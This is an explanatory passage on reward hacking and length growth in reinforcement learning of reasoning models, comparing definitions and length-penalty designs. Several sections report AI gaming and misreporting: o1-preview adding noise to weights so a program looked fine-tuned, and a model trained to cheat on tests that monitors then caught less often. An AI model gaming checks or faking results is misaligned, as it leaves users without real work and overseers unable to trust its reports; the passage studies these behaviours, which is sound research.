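Strictly speaking, C is verbose and B is not, because B's extra tokens add a point of accuracy. Padding can't raise a reward that measures only correctness, so padding alone is never hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense. However, their definition compares whole policies, regardless of what caused the differences between them. Moving from A to B would still count as hacking even if B's extra point came from a better method that needed no extra tokens, and all 6,000 tokens were padding that came from the loss.

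### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues also proved that when a policy can be any distribution over actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score.

The numbers above can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose responses can have between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. The best policy by both measures always answers correctly in 1,000 tokens, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0.9. The worst always answers incorrectly in 10,000 tokens, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of −1. A mixed policy follows the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. At $\lambda = 0.80$, it matches A's proxy reward, but its true value is only 0.52. It matches A's true value of 0.60 at $\lambda \approx 0.84$. Any mixture between these two points, such as $\lambda = 0.82$, has a higher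 proxy reward than A but a lower true value. Such a gap disappears for every policy only if the proxy and the true goal rank all policies the same way.

The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones. For any finite list of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always a safe proxy that is not equivalent to the true goal, but training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously rather than choosing from such a list.

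By this standard, even a reward that includes length is hackable if its length penalty is slightly wrong. If the correct penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens but the proxy subtracts only 0.05, a change that adds 15 points of accuracy and 2,000 tokens raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.05.

Nearly every proxy is hackable under this definition, so applying it to a particular proxy gives a developer little information. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never reach a policy that would lower the true value. Deciding whether verbosity is hacking in practice requires knowing whether training moves the policy from A towards B, and why.

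### Leaving length out of the reward

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when a designer can safely leave something out of a reward. The owner values three clean rooms equally, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more. Omissions are safe in this example as long as everything left out has a combined value no greater than that of any single thing the reward includes. Leaving out length fails this test under the trade-off above, because the harm from 6,000 extra tokens is 60 times the value of a point of accuracy.

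In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that keeps optimising an incomplete reward. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the reward counts only some of them, and limited resources mean that raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its minimum. If any of an omitted attribute remained, the system could trade a little of it for more of something the reward counts. They also identify the conditions under which the person must end up arbitrarily badly off, one of which is that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

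A correctness reward omits brevity. The theory predicts that responses will grow up to the length limit as long as extra tokens improve accuracy at all. DeepSeek's later limit was 65,536 tokens. If every 1,000 tokens lowers the true value by 0.1, even a policy that is always right would have a true value of about −5.6 when it uses the full limit. The length limit therefore bounds the damage, but the damage could still be large.

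The trade-off disappears once extra tokens stop improving accuracy, and the experiments with token budgets suggest that the gains shrink towards zero. Past that point, a reward that ignores length does not favor longer responses. The theory therefore explains a move from A to B but not from A to C.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will get it. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores is an example if raters liked those answers because they seemed thorough.

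### Comparing the result with the original policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that tracks the goal under it. Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Higher average speed normally means shorter journeys, so speed looks like a good proxy. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

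Their definition requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

Correctness can be a perfect proxy when A is the base policy. If all of A's responses have 2,000 tokens, length lowers true value by the same amount each time, so correctness and true value have a correlation of 1. But this correlation doesn't cover responses of 8,000 tokens, which A never writes. Optimising for correctness leads to B, whose true value is far below A's, so B counts as hacking. C also counts if training on the correctness reward produced it, because this definition doesn't require the proxy reward to rise.

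*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It does rule out fewer proxies, but it covers the move to C, which theirs does not. It can also miss a lot of verbosity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 62 points during training. At the rate above, that gain would offset about 6,200 extra tokens per response, so a policy could add thousands of useless tokens and still be better than the model it started from.

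Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their definition on RLHF, using a large reward model to represent the true goal and a smaller one as the proxy. Without a penalty for diverging from the base policy, training on the small model's scores lowered the large model's score from 16.4 to 9.2. With a well-chosen KL penalty, the large model's score rose to 16.8. The large model is only a stand-in for human judgement, but the result fits the idea that a proxy fails when the policy produces unfamiliar text. A program that checks answers stays accurate on such text, but its score can still stop correlating with the designer's full goal, which includes length.

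### Where researchers disagree

Fatemi and colleagues call length growth driven by the loss "fundamentally different from reward hacking", which they define as exploiting an unintended shortcut to maximise reward without genuinely solving the task. They argue that responses grow because of how training computes the loss from the reward, not because the model manipulates a badly designed reward.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Their experiment supports it in one case, because writing more could not raise the reward on the four unsolvable problems. The growth would not be hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition either. The weaker premise is that the loss causes most of the growth in ordinary training. The theorem about PPO depends largely on dividing the loss by response length, and responses still grew somewhat when Liu and colleagues removed that division from GRPO.

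Wang and colleagues take the opposite position in their 2026 survey, calling the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. They give examples but no count to show that it is the most common. They say hacking occurs when training shifts probability to outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective, and they trace verbosity mainly to the length bias of reward models.

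The main example comes from experiments by Singhal and colleagues, which show that the policy used length to gain reward. They don't clearly show that the true quality of the answers fell, since simulated raters preferred the longer answers more often than not. But those raters may also have been biased towards length, so whether this was hacking depends on how far the designer should trust their preference.

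The two positions are compatible so far, because Fatemi and colleagues are writing about rewards for correctness, while most of the survey's evidence concerns reward models that favour length. They conflict when the survey extends its claim to any proxy that fails to capture the full objective. According to the survey, models rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning may produce repetitive thoughts and useless self-correction, especially when a reward model favours dense logical steps. If an incomplete reward is enough to cause this, useless tokens should multiply even when the loss has no length bias, which mostly should not happen if Fatemi and colleagues are right.

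Researchers could settle this by removing every dependence on length from the loss, training on correctness alone, and measuring how many of the added tokens improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues came closest to running this experiment. With their corrected loss, length eventually levelled off, which counts against the survey's broad claim, but they did not measure how many of the tokens added before then were useful.

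The rest of the disagreement is about words. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a test for reward hacking, counts a response as hacking if it passes the check but is actually wrong. It states that in mathematics, matching the final answer leaves no loophole to exploit. This is reasonable if the true goal is a correct answer, but a designer who also wants brevity has a different true goal. The table shows how each definition would classify the two moves:

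| Definition of hacking | From A to B | From A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues: the proxy reward rises and the true value falls | Yes | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues: training on a correlated proxy leaves the true value below the original policy's | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues: probability shifts to outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective | Yes | Arguable |
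| Fatemi and colleagues: a shortcut raises the reward without solving the task | No | No |
| *Countdown-Code*: a response passes the check but is wrong | No | No |

The third row is arguable for C. Its long correct responses get the maximum reward even though they are worth less than A's short ones, but A's get the maximum reward too.

### Which score is the proxy?

The answer for C can change if the proxy is something other than the checker's score. GRPO's length normalisation gives each response an effective reward of $(r-p)/L$, where $r$ is the checker's score, $p$ the success rate and $L$ the length. Suppose that A's responses all have 2,000 tokens. Suppose also that C's correct responses have 2,000 tokens and its wrong ones 32,000, which gives the average of 8,000 in the table. With $p = 0.8$, the average effective reward is

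$$\text{A:}\quad 0.8 \times \frac{0.2}{2{,}000} - 0.2 \times \frac{0.8}{2{,}000} = 0$$

$$\text{C:}\quad 0.8 \times \frac{0.2}{2{,}000} - 0.2 \times \frac{0.8}{32{,}000} = 0.000075$$

If the effective reward is the proxy, moving from A to C is reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it raises the proxy while the true value falls from 0.60 to zero.

The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues against stretching the term this way. One could assign an implicit reward to any training process, even imitation of examples, and then every unwanted behaviour would count as hacking. The objection is weaker for GRPO, where the effective reward follows exactly from the formula. Still, keeping the two cases apart is more useful because they call for different investigations. A developer who hears "reward hacking" will inspect the checker, which is working correctly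 here, and may never look at how the code averages the loss.

The term "hidden incentive" covers both cases without this problem. Fatemi and colleagues' company, Wand AI, accepts the idea in its article *From Prolixity to Precision*, which repeats that the growth in length is not reward hacking but urges developers to understand the "hidden incentives" of reinforcement learning.

### Reward can shape a model that doesn't seek it

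Words such as "exploit" and "hack" suggest that the model is trying to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a model with reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations may have involved only the task.

Turner's argument about selection applies well to verbosity. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward. Similarly, if re-checking tends to accompany correct answers, training strengthens re-checking even if the model has no idea how a grader will score it. Turner makes a similar point about the loss. When Wand AI writes that a model learns to extend its responses "to dilute the impact of negative rewards", the phrase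 can only describe the effect of the updates, as the same article says that no deliberate strategy is involved.

Turner's argument is limited because it mainly covers algorithms in the same family as PPO, and Turner had not yet analysed what changes when a language model learns from text before reinforcement learning. Such a model may already have learned what graders and rewards are. The writer Gwern also objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

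OpenAI's alignment blog defines a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking could make a model verbose, but none of the mechanisms described so far requires it. Long responses are therefore not evidence that a model is reward-seeking.

### How verbosity compares with tampering

Wang and colleagues rank reward hacks by what the model exploits. Verbosity is at the lowest level, with other surface features such as flattery. The higher levels are, in ascending order, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and interference with the environment, such as rewriting the tests a program must pass. Skalse and colleagues likewise treat reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking.

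Whether a model pads its answers for a reward model or rewrites a test, the score leaves out something the designer wanted, and training strengthens whatever earns the score. But the consequences are very different. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a case in which researchers at the evaluation group METR asked models to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the program did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview had the program copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, so that the copy looked fine-tuned.

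The user of that program got nothing of value, whereas a long response that ends in the right answer still solves the user's problem, though it wastes time and money. The noise also hid the program's failure, while excess length is easy to detect by counting tokens. Padding does mislead readers, but more mildly, by making them too confident in the answer.

Tampering also requires the model to act on the check by finding and changing the test file, which often breaks a rule it was given. A model can be verbose without any information that a check exists, and verbosity breaks no rule unless someone has asked for brevity. Finally, a length limit restricts the harm a verbose response can do, but nothing comparable limits the damage an agent can do once it interferes with the systems around it.

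The same essay distinguishes two meanings of reward hacking that often go together. In the first, a badly specified reward reinforces something the developer didn't want during training. The second, which the essay calls task gaming, is cheating on a task that someone has set, and it can arise without a faulty reward. Verbosity learned from a reward model is usually reward hacking only in the first sense. The essay also gives the example of a reward model that makes a policy overuse a word such as "genuinely", and considers such trivial cases completely unconcerning.

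### Do learned hacks spread?

Verbosity would be more worrying if a model that learned a harmless hack went on to learn serious ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that training on apparently benign shortcuts can teach a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator. To measure how far one kind of hacking spread, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it on unseen tasks.

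Some of the new tasks were also programming problems, but their tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the model cheated on 38% of tasks after training, up from 3%. Cheating rose only slightly on a second set, based on repairs to real software, and on short writing tasks that state a flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful". The hack therefore spread mainly to similar work. But the model already cheated often on the writing tasks before training, so the small rise there is weak evidence that cheating doesn't spread to unfamiliar tasks.

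Khursheed and colleagues repeated the training on versions of the model that had first learned a set of written principles, including one never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat on programming tasks, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. On the writing tasks, they continued to cheat less than the ordinary model. The principles had also taught them to prefer American companies over foreign ones, and rewarding rule-breaking often weakened this unrelated preference. This suggests that the training affected more than cheating, but it does not show wider misbehaviour, and further training of any kind might have weakened the preference.

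The behaviour that spread in these experiments was cheating on tests. Khursheed and colleagues did not reward length, so their results don't show whether training that makes a model verbose also makes it more likely to cheat.

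## Can the reward be rewritten to favour short, correct responses?

A program that only checks answers gives a correct response the same score at any length. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every token favours shorter responses, but it can also train the policy to stop attempting problems that need long solutions. Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each loses 0.2 for every 1,000 tokens. On a problem that takes 6,000 tokens to solve, a correct response scores −0.2, while a wrong response of 100 tokens scores −0.02.

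A smaller length penalty still favours giving up, but only on harder problems. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, a 6,000-token attempt loses 0.12 and giving up after 100 tokens loses 0.002, so the attempt scores higher on average only if it succeeds more than about 12% of the time. The model may therefore stop attempting hard problems before it has learned to solve them.

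GRPO can make this worse. When every response in a group is wrong, the advantages depend only on length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the length penalty. Two wrong responses of 100 and 6,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.2 or 0.002. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added length terms of several strengths to the reward. In every run, length fell quickly and the task reward also fell.

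### Keeping wrong responses from profiting

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published an early alternative. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compared each response's length $L_i$ with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives $s_i$ on top of its ordinary reward. A wrong one receives $s_i$ only if $s_i$ is negative, and otherwise 0. For example, if two correct responses have 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and two wrong ones have 2,000 and 5,000, the correct ones receive +0.5 and 0, and the wrong ones receive 0 and −0.5. The wrong response of 2,000 tokens has an $s_i$ of +0.25, but it receives 0 because wrong responses get no bonus for being short.

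With this term, every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. But when every response in a group is wrong, the model can still be rewarded for giving up early, because the longest response scores −0.5 and the shortest scores 0, which is above the group's average. The Kimi Team left the penalty off during an initial phase of training, after which a model should produce fewer groups with no correct response.

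Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, removed this remaining incentive by giving every wrong response zero, whatever its length. A correct response earns

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to that problem, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Because $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct response earns more than a wrong one.

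Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, uses

$$R' = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar{L}}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the whole group. If $R$ is 0 or 1, this too affects only correct responses. The advantage of multiplying is that it also works with graded scores, such as those from a reward model, where no line separates correct from wrong. A poor response then has little to gain from being short. The scores must not be negative, though, since shrinking a negative score would reward length. Li and colleagues therefore convert reward-model scores to values between 0 and 1 first.

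The simplest design is truncation, which gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a length limit. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also describes a softer version, used in DAPO, where the penalty starts at a lower threshold and grows until the limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a threshold of 12,000, a response of 14,000 tokens would receive half of the maximum penalty.

The table gives the total reward for the four responses above under each design:

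| Reward | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.2 per 1,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Kimi Team and colleagues | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, $\alpha = 0.33$ | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

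### How the size of the penalty can cancel out

Arora and Zanette trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for only 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its responses on MATH500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. Stronger penalties shortened responses further but also reduced accuracy more.

The penalty cut the largest share of tokens on easy problems. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the model used 77% fewer tokens on the school problems of GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024 than it did after the same training with $\alpha = 0$. Training with no penalty also shortened responses on MATH500 and AIME, so comparing with the original model would overstate the penalty's effect.

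Arora and Zanette also prove that the best policy under their reward is still always correct. The proof assumes that the policy can take any form and can produce a correct response to every problem. A real model never fully meets these conditions, and the measured losses in accuracy are small but not zero.

Their most useful warning concerns GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose every response to an easy problem is correct and the rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has the advantage

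$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The penalty's weight, $\alpha$, cancels out, so a developer who cautiously chose a tiny $\alpha$ would get the same pressure as one who chose a large $\alpha$. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply. In their main runs, they subtract the average reward of the other responses and don't divide.

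Li and colleagues later tested the same penalty over 800 steps, and their results look consistent with this cancellation. On MATH500, weights of 0.01 and 0.2 gave nearly the same length, 1,349 and 1,265 tokens, compared with 5,788 for ordinary GRPO. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0% and 60.5% respectively, but it didn't fall on the much harder AIME 2024. If these runs divided by the standard deviation, we would expect the damage on easy problems, because they produce most of the groups in which every response is correct.

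In their own method, Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. They then choose the largest $\alpha$ that almost never gives a negative advantage to a top-scoring response of average length. In a test with a reward model, ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the multiplied reward, the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher (92.8 against 90.6).

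### Should hard problems carry a smaller penalty?

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two flaws in penalties on correct responses. Let a correct response earn $1 - \gamma L$ and a wrong one 0, and let $\bar{L}_C$ be the average length of the correct responses. With a success rate of $p$ in the group, the average reward is $p(1 - \gamma \bar{L}_C)$. Before any division, a correct response then has the advantage

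$$A = (1 - p) - \gamma\,(L - p\,\bar{L}_C)$$

The formula compares the response's length with $p\bar{L}_C$, although the natural comparison is with $\bar{L}_C$, the average length of the correct responses. If two of eight responses are correct and average 4,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,000 tokens, so a correct response of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

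Dilution is probably less harmful than it sounds. The same average is subtracted from every reward in the group, so the gap between the advantages of two correct responses still depends only on their difference in length. The average correct response also keeps a positive advantage, $(1-p)(1-\gamma\bar{L}_C)$, as long as its reward is positive. The main drawback is that solving a problem earns less reward when it takes many tokens. With $\gamma = 0.1$ per 1,000 tokens, a correct response earns 0.95 if it uses 500 tokens and 0.2 if it uses 8,000.

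The second flaw is that a fixed $\gamma$ does not adjust to difficulty. A value mild enough for hard problems may be too weak to remove padding from easy ones. Peng and colleagues address both flaws by computing the length term separately, among correct responses only, and multiplying it by the success rate. The penalty is then strongest on problems the model always solves and weakens as the success rate falls.

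They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several rewards:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| GRPO with a linear length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Peng and colleagues | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The new reward did well, but the linear penalty did more harm on the easy benchmark than on the hard one, the opposite of what the mismatch predicts. It lowered the score by nine points on the easy benchmark, where a fixed penalty should have been too lenient, and by less than two points on the hard one, or about half a problem out of 30. The reason may again be that standard GRPO, which this run used, divides by the standard deviation.

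Peng and colleagues also removed each part of their method in turn. When they stopped scaling the penalty by success rate, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When they kept the scaling but compared lengths across the mixed group, responses on MATH500 grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. If dilution exaggerates the penalty, the responses should have become shorter. The experiment therefore supports scaling the penalty by success rate more than it supports the dilution account.

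A length term can also give an advantage the wrong sign. In a group where nearly every response is correct, a long correct one may score below the average, so training makes it less likely. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, also noticed that an ordinary wrong response could have a positive advantage, because the −1 they gave to responses over the length limit lowered the group's average. They clip the advantages so that a correct response always has a positive one and a wrong response never does.

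Tan and colleagues also target the re-checks that basic GRPO reinforces along with the useful steps. A second model finds the first sentence that reaches the correct answer, and the reasoning after that sentence gets a smaller advantage, which shrinks further with each re-check or alternative attempt. With their settings, one re-check lowers the advantage of this part to 80% and many lower it towards 50%, so training still reinforces the re-checks, but less strongly.

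Together with a length penalty, this cut the average response length of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four mathematics benchmarks from 7,591 tokens to 4,656. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%. Ordinary GRPO reached 71.3% but barely shortened responses.

Song and Zheng go furthest in protecting hard problems. They first train for accuracy, then reward short responses only on problems where every sampled response is correct. The added reward is $\lambda(1 - L/L_{\max})$, where $L_{\max}$ is the token limit. The ordinary rewards in such a group are all equal, and the advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so $\lambda$ cancels out. Accuracy still rose slightly in this second stage, from 55.3% to 56.1% over five benchmarks. The stage was short and kept a KL penalty, which may have limited any harm to accuracy.

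### When the reasoning disappears

Some penalties remove nearly all the reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3.1-8B with a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. Its responses shrank to an average of 9 tokens, enough for little more than a final answer, and its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 15.9% under ordinary GRPO. With the Kimi reward, responses averaged 98 tokens and accuracy was 13.3%.

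The authors call this length collapse. In a similar run with Qwen2.5-7B, the reward kept rising while the responses shrank, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem. With another penalty, both the reward and the length fell, which the authors call training collapse.

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) computed the advantages of six kinds of response to 200 mathematics questions and showed that a length reward can favour answers without reasoning. Under one published length reward, a wrong answer of five tokens with no reasoning had a slightly positive advantage (+0.04), while a partly correct attempt of 457 tokens that ended in a wrong answer had an advantage of −1.28. Under the reward of Arora and Zanette, a bare wrong answer gained nothing, but a bare correct answer had the highest advantage, +1.25. A model that guesses well on easy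 problems could therefore learn to stop reasoning even when wrong responses receive zero reward.

To avoid this, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the token count with a learned conciseness score. A large model rewrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems in a concise and a redundant version, and another scored each version from 0.1 to 1 for repetition, irrelevant steps and length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 66,000 of these examples to predict the score $c$. The reward for the policy is

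$$R' = R\,\big[1 + \alpha\, c\,(s + d)\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $s$ decreases during training, and $d$ increases with the success rate. Conciseness therefore counts only when the answer is correct, and counts more on easy problems.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 39.3% for ordinary GRPO, and its responses were 20% shorter. The gain came from two of the benchmarks, one of which has only 40 problems, and accuracy fell slightly on two others. When the team added the conciseness score to the reward regardless of correctness, the correctness reward on held-out problems fell by 9.8%. Restricting the bonus to correct responses therefore matters, but the team did not test the same restriction with a plain token count, so it is unclear how much the learned score itself contributes.

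Han, Krishnan and colleagues avoid a separate scoring model. They measure how much more predictable a response becomes, to the policy itself, once the question is in view:

$$R_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Here ppl is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. Words that use information from the question raise the score, and repetition lowers it, because repeated text is predictable without the question. Bare answers also score badly. On Qwen3-4B, adding this term to GRPO raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 71.4% and cut response length by 13%. Two length penalties cut length by more than 40% but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

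### Does the form of the penalty matter?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that researchers have blamed the penalty for faults in the optimisation. Their team at NVIDIA used plain truncation and changed the training around it. DLER, short for "Doing Length Penalty Right", has four ingredients:

1. **Truncation.** Any response longer than 4,000 tokens earns zero.
2. **Normalisation over the batch.** A tight limit makes rewards within a group vary more, which the team says distorts GRPO's advantages. DLER still subtracts each group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems. With GRPO's own division, accuracy kept falling. With this one, it began to recover after about 100 steps.
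3. **A higher upper limit for clipping.** With a usual setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% beyond 1.2% in one round. The tokens this affected were often improbable words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". A higher limit lets training reinforce them when they help, and kept the model's responses varied.
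4. **Dynamic sampling.** The team discards problems on which all 16 responses earn zero or all earn 1, and draws others until the batch is full. At the start, nearly half of all problems fell into the first group, mostly because every response exceeded the limit. Later, about 40% fell into the second.

Without the fourth ingredient, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, only half the limit. Adding it made them shorten quickly and then grow again, using more of the available length. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that easy problems, which the model solves in few tokens, had come to dominate training and made responses too short.

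The observation is clear, but the explanation is incomplete, because when all 16 responses earn 1, every advantage is zero and these problems should not affect the policy. They may still affect it through the batch normalisation, which also subtracts the batch's average advantage. If the code averages over tokens, long failed responses pull that average below zero, so every response to an easy problem gets a small positive advantage.

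DLER cut the average response length over five mathematics benchmarks from 10,499 tokens to 2,466 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (77%) and from 7,747 to 2,405 for the 7-billion-parameter version (69%). The team reports higher accuracy on all five benchmarks for both models. Wrong responses shrank the most. On AIME 2024, the larger model's wrong responses went from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108.

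Li and colleagues tested the larger DLER model again, with less favourable results. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens:

| Version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% (13,213) | 39.4% (14,032) | 92.1% (3,994) |
| Ordinary GRPO | 57.1% (11,079) | 44.7% (12,540) | 92.1% (5,006) |
| DLER | 49.5% (3,272) | 35.6% (3,288) | 93.2% (1,650) |
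| Group Relative Reward Rescaling | 60.1% (7,923) | 46.9% (8,582) | 94.0% (1,764) |

DLER solves about one fewer problem than the original model on each AIME test. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is more informative, because it shows how much accuracy the same model could have gained from reinforcement learning without a length limit. DLER scores about eight points lower than GRPO on AIME 2024 and nine lower on AIME 2025. On MATH500, where 4,000 tokens are usually enough, it loses no accuracy. A fixed limit seems to reduce accuracy mainly on problems that need more tokens than it allows.

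To test their main claim, Liu, Dong and colleagues combined their recipe with three other length rewards. These moved the model along the same trade-off between length and accuracy, and none made responses both shorter and more accurate. Truncation also reduced the computation needed for training, since the software can stop each response at the limit. The claim is plausible for the rewards they compared, but they did not include a plain per-token penalty. Whatever the normalisation, that penalty can give a long correct response a lower reward than a short wrong one.

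The team also tried a limit that depends on difficulty. Problems that the model solved at least half the time got a limit of 2,000 tokens, and the rest kept 4,000. This shortened the larger model's responses by another 10% but lowered its AIME 2024 score by 1.7 points.

For a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, DLER with a 6,000-token limit cut response length by more than half but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team recovered the lost accuracy without further training. They kept the largest quarter of the changes DLER had made to the model's parameters, scaled them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. Accuracy rose to 66.7%, and responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

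Short responses also make it practical to generate many at once. The larger DLER model wrote 256 responses to an AIME problem in 85 seconds, less time than the original model took to write one. At least one of the 256 was correct on 83.3% of the problems. This helps users only if they have a way to tell which response is correct.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, but brevity learned there can carry over to other tasks. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trained models only on mathematics, with its own multi-stage method, and found that responses also became shorter on science questions, commonsense reasoning, programming and tasks with long documents, with little loss of accuracy.

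### Budgets and effort settings

The penalties so far produce a model with one typical length for each kind of problem. A developer who wants several has to train several models, and Arora and Zanette note that even then $\alpha$ doesn't fix a particular number of tokens. A method called L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, puts the desired length in the prompt. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the reward is

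$$R' = R - \lambda\,|L - L_T|$$

where $L_T$ is the target. The model learns to match whatever number the user asks for. The penalty applies in both directions, so with $\lambda = 0.0001$ a correct response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 if the target was 4,000. Padding it to 4,000 tokens would earn the 0.3 back. A variant, L1-Max, avoids this by treating the target as a ceiling. The exact version also brings back the problem of giving up in a new form, because a wrong response of the right length can outscore a correct one that misses the target by more than 10,000 tokens.

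Commercial models usually offer named effort settings instead of token budgets. A developer could train these with the same kinds of penalty, naming the setting in the prompt and penalising length more at lower settings. We can't tell from the settings whether a company did this. Some settings also differ in more than length. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, uses about as much effort as "Max" but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

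## Can the choice of training problems make responses shorter?

The choice of training problems can affect response length even when neither the reward nor the loss depends on length. In several experiments, a reasoning model's responses became about half as long after training on problems it could already solve some of the time, with little loss of accuracy. The choice of problems may not be the cause, because these experiments also limited the number of tokens, which penalises length.

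### Why developers drop easy problems

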